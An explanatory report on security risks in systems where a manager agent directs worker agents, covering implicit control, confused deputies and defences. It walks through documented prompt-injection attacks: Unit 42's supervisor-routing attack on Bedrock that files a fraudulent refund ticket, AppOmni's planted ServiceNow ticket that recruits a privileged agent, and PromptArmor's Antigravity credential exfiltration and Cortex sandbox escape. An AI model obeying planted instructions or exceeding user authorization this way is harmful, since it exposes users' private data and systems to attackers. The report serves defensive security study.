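# Security risks of manager agents that direct other AI agents

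## Manager agents, workers and prompt injection

A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. An agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop and supplies with tools so that it can carry out tasks. Tools are ordinary functions that do things like query a database or send an email. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text with the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software, not the model, runs the function and adds the result to what the model reads next. The loop ends when the model writes an answer for the user instead of another tool call.

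At each step, a model can take into account only what fits in its context window, the limited stretch of text it reads before it writes. For an agent, that text includes the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, the user's request, and the tool calls and results so far. Products with a "memory" mostly work by storing text and pasting it back into the window later. Each agent has its own context window, even when the same model powers several agents, and the only information it gets about another agent's work is the text that the software copies across.

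Many systems use several agents and put one in charge. This manager agent, called an orchestrator or supervisor in some products, splits the user's task into parts, assigns them to worker agents, reads their replies and combines the results. The workers usually have the tools. The AWS guide *Use multi-agent collaboration with Amazon Bedrock Agents* describes a mortgage assistant whose manager passes each customer's question to one of three workers, which handle existing mortgages, new applications and general questions. The manager chooses a worker based on descriptions that the developer has written in plain language.

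Security is one of several reasons developers split work among agents. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* advises starting with a single agent and adding specialists only where they bring a material gain, for instance in isolating capabilities or policies from one another. An email worker that cannot open the database may be safer than one agent that can do both jobs, depending on what passes between the agents.

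A manager's model calls a worker in the same form as any other tool, and this request is an agent-as-tool call. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building AI agents* lists three types of tool: those that fetch data, those that take actions, and other agents. Docker's *Transfer Task Tool* describes the call in Docker's agent framework, which has three text fields: the worker's name, the task, and a description of the expected result. The manager waits for the worker to finish and receives the result as the tool's response. The open-source framework CrewAI has a similar tool, and CrewAI's *Collaboration* lists its fields as the task, some context and the coworker's name. In both frameworks, the manager can write any text in the task field.

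A worker has its own standing instructions and list of tools, and it receives the manager's text in place of a person's request. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) define a hierarchical agent-as-tool system so that every worker treats the agent that called it as its user. The system is a triple (A, H, T), where A is the set of agents, H is a tree that records which agent may call which, with the manager A₀ at its root, and T is the set of all tools, made up of the individual agents' sets T₀, T₁ and so on. The human user talks only to A₀.

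### One request, message by message

The smallest useful case, also from Peters-Gill and colleagues, has three agents. The manager has no tools (T₀ = ∅). A database worker has one tool, which reads records (T₁ = {read_sql}), and an email worker has one tool, which sends email (T₂ = {send_email}).

Suppose a recruiter types, "Email Julie a summary of the job applicants." The manager's context window then holds its standing instructions, the descriptions of the two workers and the recruiter's request. It contains no applicant data, and the manager cannot send anything itself.

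The manager first calls the database worker with an instruction such as "Retrieve the complete job applicant information from the database." That example comes from a run that Peters-Gill and colleagues published, in which the summary went out by Slack instead of email. The database worker receives the instruction, its own standing instructions and the description of read_sql. It does not receive the recruiter's sentence or any mention of Julie.

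Next the database worker writes a query that selects every row of the applicants table. The software runs the query and puts the rows into the worker's context window, and the worker reports them to the manager. The manager receives the report as the result of a tool call, just as it would receive a weather forecast or a search result.

The manager condenses the report and calls the email worker with roughly this instruction: "Send this summary to Julie by email: Alice Chen is a machine-learning engineer with five years' experience; Ben Ortiz has four years in backend engineering; Priya Shah, a data scientist, has six." The worker receives all of that as one string. Nothing in the format separates the instruction from the summary, so the worker's model has to infer from the wording where one ends and the other begins. Here it infers correctly and calls send_email with Julie as the recipient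 and the three descriptions as the message. It passes the confirmation to the manager, which tells the recruiter that the email has been sent.

| Agent | Tools | Task text in its context window by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | none | The recruiter's request; the database worker's report; the email worker's confirmation |
| Database worker | read_sql | The manager's instruction to fetch the records; the rows themselves |
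| Email worker | send_email | The manager's instruction, with the summary inside it; the confirmation of sending |

Only one agent can query the database, but text derived from it ends up in all three context windows. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their version on agents built with CaMeL, a protective design that hides the records from the planning model. The version above uses the ordinary design, in which each model reads whatever it receives.

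Some frameworks let workers see more than this. Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for building on AI models, has a setting that relays the conversation history to a worker or withholds it (*AgentCollaborator*). With the setting on, the database worker would also see the recruiter's side of the conversation. AWS recommends turning it on where continuity matters, but warns that long histories may confuse simpler workers (*Introducing multi-agent collaboration capability for Amazon Bedrock (preview)*).

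### Ways of arranging the agents

The manager in the example chooses its next worker after reading the last reply, without being told in advance which worker to call or how often. CrewAI calls this the hierarchical process. According to CrewAI's *Processes*, the manager, rather than the developer, assigns tasks based on what each worker can do, then reviews the output and judges whether the task is complete. Developers can write their own manager or have CrewAI generate one. CrewAI's *Hierarchical Process* suggests attaching tools to the individual agents that will do the work.

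Bedrock's supervisor mode works in much the same way. The supervisor breaks down or paraphrases the request, calls workers one after another or in parallel, and uses their replies to decide whether more work is needed. It can also use its own tools, but a manager can be configured without any. Workers can manage other workers, though AWS set a soft limit of three layers when it previewed the feature in December 2024.

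The service's other mode, supervisor with routing, puts a router in front of the supervisor. *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents*, a study by Unit 42, the threat-research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes how this mode handles requests. The router sends a simple, well-scoped request straight to the appropriate worker, whose answer goes to the user without involving the supervisor. It sends a complex or ambiguous request to the supervisor. The recruiter's question "How many applicants do we have?" would probably go directly to the database worker. The request to email Julie needs two workers, so it would go to the supervisor.

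Both modes belong to a product that AWS has renamed Bedrock Agents Classic and closed to new customers on July 30, 2026. Existing customers can keep using it, with no planned end date, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Agents Classic maintenance mode*. In its successor, AgentCore, developers can still build a supervisor with the same agent-as-tool call, by exposing each worker as a tool. AWS acknowledges that routing is "not straightforward today", and full multi-agent collaboration requires custom code.

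In a handoff, by contrast, the first agent gives up control. OpenAI's example is a triage agent that passes a customer to a billing agent or a refund agent, which then becomes responsible for the reply. The new agent can receive a filtered version of the conversation so far. OpenAI contrasts this with using agents as tools, where the manager keeps responsibility for the final answer and calls specialists as helpers. If the manager in the running example handed off to the email worker, the recruiter would talk to the email worker from then on, and the manager would not read the worker's report.

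Developers can also set the order of tasks themselves. In CrewAI's default sequential process, tasks run in the order the developer listed them, and the output of each serves as context for the next. For the recruiter's request, the developer would list a database task and then an email task, and no model would choose between them. However, a sequential process does not always fix the calls that agents make within a task. CrewAI's own examples include a sequential crew whose agents may delegate to one another while they work. CrewAI now leaves delegation off unless the developer turns it on.

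Figures on how many organizations run manager-led teams are hard to find, and the closest ones from 2026 are broader. McKinsey's annual survey, *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), covers agents of every kind, including those that work alone. It found that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with revenues above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier, while the share at smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent. *One in five enterprises can't stop a runaway AI agent's spending* (Plumb, 2026) reports VentureBeat survey data showing that the median enterprise runs three agent-orchestration platforms, partly because buyers do not fully trust any single vendor's security and permission controls. Such a company may have three different sets of rules for what one agent can ask of another.

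### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the system. Unit 42's researchers did this when they posed as ordinary chatbot users and got a Bedrock worker to misuse its tool. In indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something an agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a database record.

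An attacker can carry out indirect injection without access to the agent, and the person using the agent may be honest. For example, a job applicant could write in the free-text box of an application form that any AI system reading the record should describe this candidate as outstanding. The applicant never logs in to the company's system. The instruction stays in the database until someone asks the agent for a summary.

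This can work because an ordinary model receives instructions and data as one stream, with no separate channel for commands. Before each step, the software joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and the tool results into a single sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words encoded as numbers. Markers in the sequence show where the user's turn or a tool result begins, and developers train models to give instructions in some positions more weight than instructions in others. But the markers are tokens too, and giving weight to them is only a tendency learned in training. A sentence inside a tool result can therefore affect the output in the same way as a sentence from the user.

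Developers have largely solved a similar problem in older software, SQL injection. An attacker types database commands into a field meant for something like a surname, and a carelessly written program passes them to the database, which executes them. The fix is to send the command and the values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argues that language models offer no equivalent. Developers can train models to give instructions priority, or mark which text is data, but the NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* says these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on "a technology that inherently does not distinguish between the two". An NCSC official quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* said that inside the model "there is only ever 'next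 token'", and thought it very possible that no one will ever mitigate prompt injection as completely as SQL injection.

Filters and training still help. Unit 42 ran its attacks with Bedrock's protections switched off, and the service's built-in filter for prompt attacks stopped all of them once it was turned on. But a filter that stops a known set of attacks may not stop new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues point out that defences that retrain the model or clean up its input mostly rely on learned behaviour, so they give no hard guarantee. Such a guarantee has to come from the software around the model, which decides what text each agent receives and which of its tool calls run.

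## Implicit control: how the power to instruct becomes the power to act

Before software can restrict a system's agents, the developer needs to know what each agent can do, and a list of the agent's tools is not enough to show this. The manager in the recruiter's example has no tools, no password for the database and no account on the mail server. Yet when it wrote "Send this summary to Julie by email", the email worker sent it, because that worker treats the manager's text as a request from its user.

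Implicit control is the power to cause actions through other agents' tools by instructing those agents, without holding the tools oneself. *Paradigm Regained* (Miller and Shapiro, 2003) draws a similar distinction in computer security between a program's permissions, which cover what it may do to things it can access directly, and its authority, which also covers effects it can cause through other programs. In the paper's example, Alice may read a password file and Bob may not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file without having permission. A manager agent is in Bob's position, except that its workers also act on the outside world.

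A manager agent can have implicit control without holding any credentials. A credential is a secret, such as a password or access token, that a program presents to a service to prove what it may do. Revoking a credential stops the agent that was using it, but the manager has none to revoke. If the manager instructs an email worker to send messages, the mail server's log would show the worker as the sender of every message, so an audit of who holds which credentials could miss the manager.

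The risk exists even when the manager has no bad goals of its own. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) assumes that the agents are benign and that the attacker controls only content the agents may read. A manager trained to serve the recruiter can still pass on an instruction that a job applicant wrote.

Implicit control also differs from a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. The manager is also a single point of failure, since no worker gets a task if it crashes. But the risk from implicit control arises when the manager keeps running and issues well-formed instructions that serve an attacker's purpose. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, a study of data theft through manager-led systems, call the manager "a single point of control that must remain reliable". A backup manager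 would help after a crash, but it would read the same planted text and might make the same mistake.

### Effective reach

In the notation of Peters-Gill and colleagues, the tree for the running example is H = {(A₀, A₁), (A₀, A₂)}, where the first agent in each pair may call the second. Every agent except the manager has exactly one parent. The ability to call a worker appears in H and not in the tool sets, so T₀ can be empty even though the manager directs all the work.

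Implicit control can be read off this description by following the tree downward. Let R(i), a notation introduced here, stand for the effective reach of agent i: all the tools it can cause to be used, directly or through agents that obey it. Then

R(i) = Tᵢ ∪ R(j₁) ∪ R(j₂) ∪ …

where j₁, j₂ and so on are the workers directly below agent i. An agent with no workers reaches only its own tools, so R(1) = {read_sql} and R(2) = {send_email}. For the manager, R(0) = ∅ ∪ {read_sql} ∪ {send_email} = {read_sql, send_email}. The agent with no tools has the largest reach in the system.

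The manager can also carry the output of one tool to the input of another. Suppose it has six workers with one tool each. It can take data from any of the six tools and pass it to any of the other five, which makes 6 × 5 = 30 ordered pairs. No worker can connect any of these pairs by itself. A seventh worker with one tool would add 12 pairs, for a total of 7 × 6 = 42. Many of the pairs will be harmless. If three of the original six tools only fetch data and the other three only send it out, nine of the 30 pairs could leak data.

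R is an upper bound because the email worker may refuse or misunderstand an instruction, or other software may block the call. Miller and Shapiro likewise say of authority in general that knowing only which programs may talk to which gives "a reliable 'no' or 'maybe'". Knowing how the programs behave can tighten the bound. If ordinary code in send_email rejects every address outside the company, the manager cannot reach outside addresses through that tool. A worker's trained tendency to refuse such addresses offers less assurance, and Triedman and colleagues saw several systems get around a worker's refusal.

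R follows only instructions passed down the tree, so it also misses the influence of reports passed up. If the database worker can use its report to persuade the manager to send an email, the worker has some indirect use of send_email even though R(1) does not include it. Under Miller and Shapiro's broader notion of authority, that worker may have authority to send email.

### The confused deputy

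A confused deputy is a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its own authority. The term comes from Hardy (1988). *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language. It stored them in a file called STAT in a system directory, SYSX, and staff had given it permission to write to files there.

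SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. One user typed BILL's full name as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had a license to write in SYSX, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler could not refuse every file in another directory, because users had good reasons to put output there. It could not refuse every file in SYSX either, since someone with legitimate access might want output there. Banning only BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and programmers would have to extend the ban for each new one. The code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when staff added the license.

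Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler running with "authority stemming from two sources". It was meant to use the customer's authority for the debugging file and its own license for the statistics, but it had no way to tell the operating system which one applied to a given write. Staff added a system call for switching between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred remedy was a capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing a name, so a customer without a capability for BILL could not direct the compiler to write to it.

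The email worker is a deputy of this kind. It has standing authority to send from the company's account, and the text it acts on may combine the words of the recruiter, the manager and an applicant. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes the general pattern, in which an agent that lacks a permission sends a request to an agent that has it, and the receiving agent accepts the request as sanctioned. The report adds that developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The manager can also be a confused deputy, because an applicant who gets it to issue an instruction is using its authority over the workers.

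The problem is harder for agents than for Hardy's compiler for three reasons, according to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). An agent's decision depends on the text in its context window and can vary from run to run. Authority passes through a chain of people, operators, software and agents. The hostile request arrives inside a document, an email or a tool's response, whereas the compiler received an explicit file name.

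In the paper's example, a user authorizes a manager to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request. The manager passes the request to a finance worker without mentioning that the user authorized only reading. The worker's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify which program is calling, but it cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the call.

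Checking the user's permissions would not necessarily help. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines a confused-deputy attack as one in which the agent has permission to access a resource but the authenticated user does not. In its example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary, and the agent uses its own access to answer. Software could stop this by applying the employee's permissions to the query. The same check would not stop the attack in the recruiter's case, because the recruiter is allowed to read the applications and send email, and the applicant, who lacks permission, never logged in.

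### How a manager reunites what the workers kept apart

Developers often separate agents that read from agents that act so that a deceived reading agent can do little harm. This separation offers less protection when text passes between them. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) notes that a pattern like Hardy's can arise when one agent retrieves, summarizes and forwards untrusted content to a more privileged one.

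Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warns in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* against giving one agent the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant an instruction that makes it fetch private data and send it to them. Removing any one of them prevents this attack. Outside communication includes loading an image from a web address or showing the user a link to click, because the agent can put stolen data in the address.

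The division of tools in the running example seems to follow this advice.

| Agent | Private data | Untrusted content | Outside communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database worker, own tools | yes | yes, in applicants' free-text answers | no |
| Email worker, own tools | no | no | yes |
| Manager, own tools | no | no | no |
| Manager, through its workers | yes | yes | yes |

The manager connects the two workers, which gives a malicious instruction in an applicant's record a way to get data out. Without that connection, the database worker might follow the instruction and collect every record, but it could not send them anywhere. A developer cannot simply remove the connection, because fulfilling the recruiter's own request also requires passing applicant data from the database to an email.

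The email worker's position also changes during the task. At first it can only send email. Once the manager gives it a summary, it has a tool for outside communication and a context window containing private data and possibly an applicant's planted text. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove the related result that individually secure agents can form an insecure hierarchy.

Capabilities split between agents have also been combined in an attack on a commercial product. Willison, in *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Antigravity, Google's programming environment. The attacker hid instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as an integration guide. The main agent, running Google's Gemini model, read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's workspace, and used a browser subagent to send them to a malicious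 site.

### Whether a manager concentrates risk

The argument that managers concentrate risk has four premises, each open to reasonable objection: a manager can reach every tool held by the agents below it, those agents follow its instructions, it reads text written by outsiders, and that text can change the instructions it gives. If all four hold, an attacker who deceives only the manager may be able to use every agent's tools.

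A single agent that holds every tool has the same reach as a manager whose workers hold those tools between them. If one agent has both read_sql and send_email, its reach is {read_sql, send_email}, the same as the manager's, and it does not need a worker's cooperation. Adding a manager therefore concentrates risk only by comparison with agents that nobody has connected. A developer who splits one powerful agent into a manager and two workers does not increase any agent's reach, but does make that reach harder to see. A reviewer can spot the lethal trifecta in one agent's configuration, whereas the three-agent version has three tool lists that each look safer.

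Workers don't always obey the manager, so each one is another chance to stop the attack. If the manager passes on a planted instruction in 20 percent of attempts and the email worker refuses half of those instructions, the attack succeeds in 10 percent of attempts. But the worker often has less information than the manager had. "Email this list to the external auditor" looks like routine work to an agent that never saw the recruiter's request. The agents may also run on the same model, and Reid and colleagues warn that such agents share blind spots.

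Exposure to outsiders' text depends on the task and the developer's choices. Reid and colleagues recommend that agents exchange structured forms instead of free text, with fields such as a claim number, a date and an amount. If the recruiter asks how many people applied, the database worker can reply in a field that accepts only whole numbers, so the reply cannot carry an instruction for the manager to email someone. A request for a summary is harder to secure because the recruiter wants to know what applicants wrote, and a text box that holds this can also hold an instruction.

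Some models are getting better at ignoring planted instructions. One recent model resisted every attack in Peters-Gill and colleagues' benchmark without extra protection, though they caution that stronger attacks might succeed. Willison writes of products that promise to catch 95 percent of attacks that, in web security, 95 percent "is very much a failing grade", and the same criticism applies here. An attacker can keep rewording an instruction until one version works, and when a manager is in charge, one success may give the attacker access to every tool the manager can reach.

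So the argument is sound for systems in which free text from outsiders reaches the manager and at least one worker can do something harmful, but it is weak where the manager receives only numbers or fixed choices.

A central manager also has a security advantage over a group of equals. Naik and colleagues point out that only the manager has information about all the workers. The workers are not told that the others exist, which limits what a compromised worker can do. If six agents can all instruct one another, each can reach the group's six tools through chains of instruction, so an attacker has six agents to choose from. If the same six work under a manager, only the manager has that reach, and the developer has one obvious place to add checks. Hiding workers from one another gives only limited protection, however. A hijacked database worker does not need to be told that an email worker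 exists if its report can get the manager to find one, and Naik and colleagues' own attack took this route.

Suppose the recruiter's company adds a communications manager between the top manager and the email worker. The tools at the bottom of the tree are the same, so the top manager's reach doesn't change. The communications manager has no tools of its own, but it can reach send_email through the email worker, so two agents now have implicit control over that tool.

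Extra levels can still limit damage. If the six workers with one tool each are split evenly between two middle managers, each middle manager can connect 3 × 2 = 6 ordered pairs of workers, for a total of 12. The other 18 of the 30 pairs can be connected only through the top manager. If most untrusted text stops at the middle level, an attacker will probably have fewer routes. However, the extra level adds another handover at which a restriction can be lost, as the read-only limit was in the invoice example.

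### Faulty workers and deceived managers

Experiments on reliability seem to favor hierarchies. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, tested six existing multi-agent systems, two for each of three arrangements. In linear systems, each agent passes its work to the next. In flat systems, the agents talk to one another as equals. In hierarchical systems, one agent is above others that also talk among themselves. In one of the two hierarchical systems tested, two agents debate an answer and a judge decides.

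Four of the six systems wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged the quality of texts, while the other two handled only code. The systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models. The researchers made one agent faulty at a time. In some tests they rewrote the agent's standing instructions so that it would make subtle mistakes while appearing to do its job. In others they intercepted its messages and inserted errors, by default into a fifth of the lines or sentences.

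Average performance fell by 5.5 percent in the hierarchical systems, 10.5 percent in the flat ones and 23.7 percent in the linear ones. The order was the same for both models and both methods. The exact sizes are less certain, because the paper's conclusion gives drops of 12.1 and 9.2 percent for the hierarchical systems under the two methods. Huang and colleagues attribute the hierarchical systems' advantage to redundancy. The agent at the top sees several versions of an answer from agents doing the same subtask, so it has a good chance of rejecting a bad one.

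Checking helped the weaker arrangements too. In a linear system, rewriting the coder's instructions lowered the score on programming problems from 76.2 to 43.3. The researchers then told every agent to challenge the messages it received and added an inspector to correct messages in transit. Together, these changes raised the score to 75.0, recovering about 96 percent of the loss.

More recent work also finds that a central coordinator limits the spread of errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared arrangements across 260 configurations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Agents that worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked their output before combining it.

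In the hierarchical systems, Huang and colleagues made a debater or a problem-solver faulty but not the agent above it, so these results concern only mistakes that start below the top. They compared higher and lower roles in one flat and one linear system, and faults in the agent that hands out the work did more harm. On the programming problems, the flat system scored 25.3 with a faulty instructor and 29.3 with a faulty assistant, while the linear system scored 22.0 with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. Huang and colleagues suggest that the flat system's assistant has trouble recognizing bad instructions because its role is only to follow them. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (2025), which studied chains of a planner, an executor and a critic, similarly traces most unrecoverable failures to a flawed plan at the first step.

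Redundant workers offer little protection against a deceived manager. Three database workers could return identical, accurate lists of applicants, and the manager could still tell the email worker to send the list to a stranger. Comparing the workers' results would reveal no disagreement, because every worker has done its task correctly. An attacker can also choose wording that looks like a normal part of the job, while an accidental error would look normal only by luck.

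The damage may not appear in a performance score either. Huang and colleagues measured how good the final answers were. If the email worker sent Julie an accurate summary but also sent a copy to the applicant who planted the instruction, the system would still get full marks on a test that graded only the summary.

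## How instructions pass down through the manager to a worker's tools

An applicant who wants a copy of the recruiter's summary cannot contact the email worker, but can put text where the manager or another worker will read it. If the manager passes that text on, it reaches the email worker as an ordinary task. Researchers have used this route on commercial products, by messaging the manager as ordinary users and by planting text in a record or file.

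### A chat user's message to a worker

In a study published in April 2026, Unit 42 attacked a sample application that AWS offers for workshops on Bedrock. The application has a supervisor and three workers, which forecast energy consumption, advise on solar panels and reduce peak loads. All four agents ran on Amazon's Nova Premier model and used Bedrock's default prompt templates, the standing instructions for a router or supervisor. The researchers worked in their own AWS accounts and assumed the attacker was a legitimate user of the chat window. They did not enable Bedrock's guardrails, which filter the agents' inputs and outputs, or the pre-processing step that screens requests beforehand.

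The researchers first had to find out whether a router stood in front of the supervisor, because that determines which model reads a message first. They tested this using a difference between the default templates. The router's template lists the workers under a particular tag, while the supervisor's refers to a tool for sending messages. The researchers wrote a single message with an instruction for each case. A router would forward it to the first worker on the list, and a supervisor would answer it directly. The two cases produced different replies in the chat window, so the researchers could tell whether a router was present.

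The researchers next tried to discover the workers. The supervisor's template names the workers but forbids the supervisor to disclose them, so the researchers asked in general terms what each worker could do, without mentioning names. They made the question too broad for any one worker so that a router would pass it to the supervisor. The answer was detailed enough for them to work out each worker's purpose.

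Delivering a message to a chosen worker took more care, because a supervisor often rewrites a request before delegating it and may drop the part that makes an attack work. The researchers' message therefore described the intended worker by its job and told the supervisor to send the contents unaltered through its messaging tool. In systems with a router, the researchers only had to make the request sound like it was about the target worker's subject.

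In the last stage, the worker acted on the message, which Unit 42 shows in three separate demonstrations. In the first, the solar worker, reached through the supervisor, paraphrased its own instructions. In the second, the peak-load worker, reached through the router, described its tools and the inputs each one required. In the third, the solar worker opened a fraudulent support ticket. The message gave a customer number and reported an urgent hardware failure that had led to overcharging, for which the customer should receive a refund and free credits. The tool's log shows that the call ran with exactly the content the researchers had supplied.

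The solar worker was supposed to open tickets only for solar-panel problems that it could not resolve automatically. The tool's code evidently did not enforce this, so the model decided whether to open a ticket. It received a message from its supervisor about solar panels, with the ticket details already filled in. Unit 42 advises developers to give each agent a narrow task and have it reject unrelated requests, but this request, for a ticket about failed hardware, was related to the worker's task.

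A real customer might well be entitled to ask for a ticket, but the attacker gained control over its contents without the checks that the worker should have made first. The harm depends on what the company does with tickets. If a clerk reviews every refund, the false ticket wastes some time, but if another agent pays refunds automatically, the customer may get the money.

Unit 42 found no vulnerability in Bedrock itself, and all of these attacks failed once the researchers turned on Bedrock's guardrail against prompt attacks. The study therefore shows what can happen in an unprotected application running on one model, and it gives no success rates.

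### Planted text that recruits a stronger agent

Unit 42's attacker needed access to the chat window. In November 2025, AppOmni, which sells security software for cloud applications, described an attack that required only permission to file a support ticket. The target was Now Assist, the AI product of ServiceNow, whose software many organizations use to manage support tickets and other internal records.

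AppOmni's Aaron Costello deployed several agents in a chat channel that only an administrator could use. Two came ready-made from ServiceNow. One read incident tickets and summarized them so that staff could categorize them. The other could read, create and update records in any table that descends from the platform's task table.

Costello then created a user who could file tickets but could not read anyone else's. This user filed a ticket with instructions planted in the description field. The instructions required the agent to read the description of a second ticket and copy it into this one before doing its normal job. If the agent could not do that itself, it was allowed to find other agents that could. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the test.

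The administrator later set the first agent to work on the planted ticket, and the private description ended up in that ticket. The user who had filed the ticket could then read text that ServiceNow's access rules had blocked. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and, where the system could send mail, to email the contents of records to an outside address.

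Two background components together did the manager's job in this setup, though no agent had that title. An engine assigned tasks to agents, and an orchestrator searched for the most suitable agent. AppOmni writes that most users, and even administrators, do not realize that these components exist. An administrator who deployed the ticket-sorting agent for its modest abilities could easily have overlooked its ability to enlist the record agent.

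The two agents had different reasons to comply. The ticket-sorting agent had to read a certain field to do its job, and there it read the planted text, which described the extra step as part of that job. The record agent would have received a task to read one ticket and update another, which is what it is for. The task came through ServiceNow's own delegation system, in a session an administrator had started.

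The recruited agent also had the administrator's privileges. By default, Now Assist agents run with the privileges of the user who started the interaction, not those of whoever wrote the text they are reading. When the record agent opened the second ticket, the access check passed because the administrator was allowed to read it. This is the confused deputy problem again, but here the authority came from an honest user who was present in the session and didn't know about the request.

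Three default settings made the recruitment possible:

- Both of the language models that customers could choose for conversations supported agent discovery, the feature that lets agents find one another.
- ServiceNow automatically put agents deployed to the same chat assistant into one team, and agents could call on others in their team.
- ServiceNow marked each agent as discoverable when a developer published it.

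AppOmni says the attack also requires the agents' tools to run without asking anyone for approval. It recommends that tools which change records or send email wait for a user's consent. One system setting makes tools run autonomously even if developers have marked them as supervised, but ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* lists it as off by default.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain the risks. Costello also told The Hacker News that "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Even so, a user read a ticket that the customer's access rules were meant to protect, and a customer could have foreseen this only by understanding three easily overlooked settings.

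### What ServiceNow has changed since

According to ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents*, updated in September 2026, an agent still runs as whoever invoked it unless an administrator assigns it a dedicated account. The invoker can be a person, an automated trigger or a parent agent, so an administrator's privileges may pass down through several agents.

ServiceNow now limits how many of those privileges an agent takes on. With a role mask, an agent gets only those of the invoking user's roles that are also on a list approved for the agent, according to ServiceNow's *Role masking for AI agents*. Without a mask, it gets all of the user's roles. ServiceNow requires a mask for every agent that runs as its invoker, though the requirement can be overridden (*Define security controls for an AI agent*).

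The mask can reduce the damage from an attack like Costello's. If M does not include the administrator role, the agent cannot use that role even when an administrator invokes it. But U ∩ M does not account for the roles of the person who wrote the planted text, so an approved role that lets an agent read tickets for an honest administrator also lets it read them for an attacker who has misled it.

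The record agent has changed too. ServiceNow removed it after AppOmni reported a separate and more serious flaw in October 2025. An agent with the same name is now back in the catalogue. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, from August 2026, describes how the agent shows the user a record and changes it only if the user approves. The agent has two data-access roles, one of which is *itil*, the standard ServiceNow role for staff who work on tickets. Those limits would probably stop it from making someone an administrator, but they might not stop it from copying one ticket into another. To prevent that, an administrator would have to notice something odd in the proposed change and refuse it.

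New ServiceNow systems also deny access to any agent that has no access rule of its own, whereas earlier releases allowed it. ServiceNow's *Deny-by-default ACL configuration* acknowledges that the permissive defaults were "expanding the platform attack surface". Customers who upgrade an existing system get the stricter setting only if they opt in. That setting would not have prevented Costello's attack, because access rules govern who may invoke an agent, and the administrator was entitled to invoke both agents.

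It is less clear whether the discovery settings have changed. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Assistant Designer*, from March 2026, explains that developers can choose the chat assistants in which an agent is discoverable, and that administrators can turn discovery off. It does not mention the automatic grouping into teams, so that default may still be in place. AppOmni advised splitting agents into separate teams by task, which would keep a ticket-sorting agent away from one that can rewrite records.

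### When the manager reads the planted text itself

Planted text can reach the manager without passing through a worker. The manager in the running example has no tools, but the recruiter could attach an applicant's CV to the request, and the manager would read it before instructing either worker. Any instruction hidden in the CV could affect how the manager divides the task. The attack on Google's Antigravity also began with the main agent reading the planted web page itself.

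Coding agents are especially exposed because they read so many files that other people wrote. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists five ways for planted text to reach one:

- the README, a project's general documentation, which the agent opens when it needs to;
- AGENTS.md, a file of instructions for agents, which loads automatically;
- skill files, which hold reusable prompts for particular jobs;
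- comments inside the source code;
- the output of commands that the agent runs.

AGENTS.md is the most awkward of these for a manager. The file exists to give agents instructions, and its contents may already be in the context window when the manager writes its first task for a worker. A line requiring a certain script to run before the tests looks like any other project convention, and a manager that passes it on is doing what the project's owners would normally want. The worker then receives a setup step from its manager, without being told which file it came from or who last edited that file.

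*Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of planted files in code repositories, offers some evidence on why such text goes unnoticed. The attack success rate varied by a factor of up to 4.5 depending on the type of task the user requested. When the task was to run tests, attacks often succeeded and the agents seldom raised an alert, because they treated the planted files as project infrastructure and did not audit them. Vague requests lowered the success rate, apparently because the agents did less work before stopping.

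Cortex Code, a coding agent that was both a worker and a manager, was released on February 2, 2026 by Snowflake, a company that runs databases for other businesses. Three days later, the security company PromptArmor reported an attack on it. PromptArmor's *Snowflake Cortex AI Escapes Sandbox and Executes Malware* describes how a user asks Cortex for help with an open-source project found online, and the main agent sends a subagent to explore the files. Text planted at the end of the project's README convinces the subagent that it has to run a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it on the user's computer. A flaw in Cortex's command checks allowed the command to run without anyone's approval.

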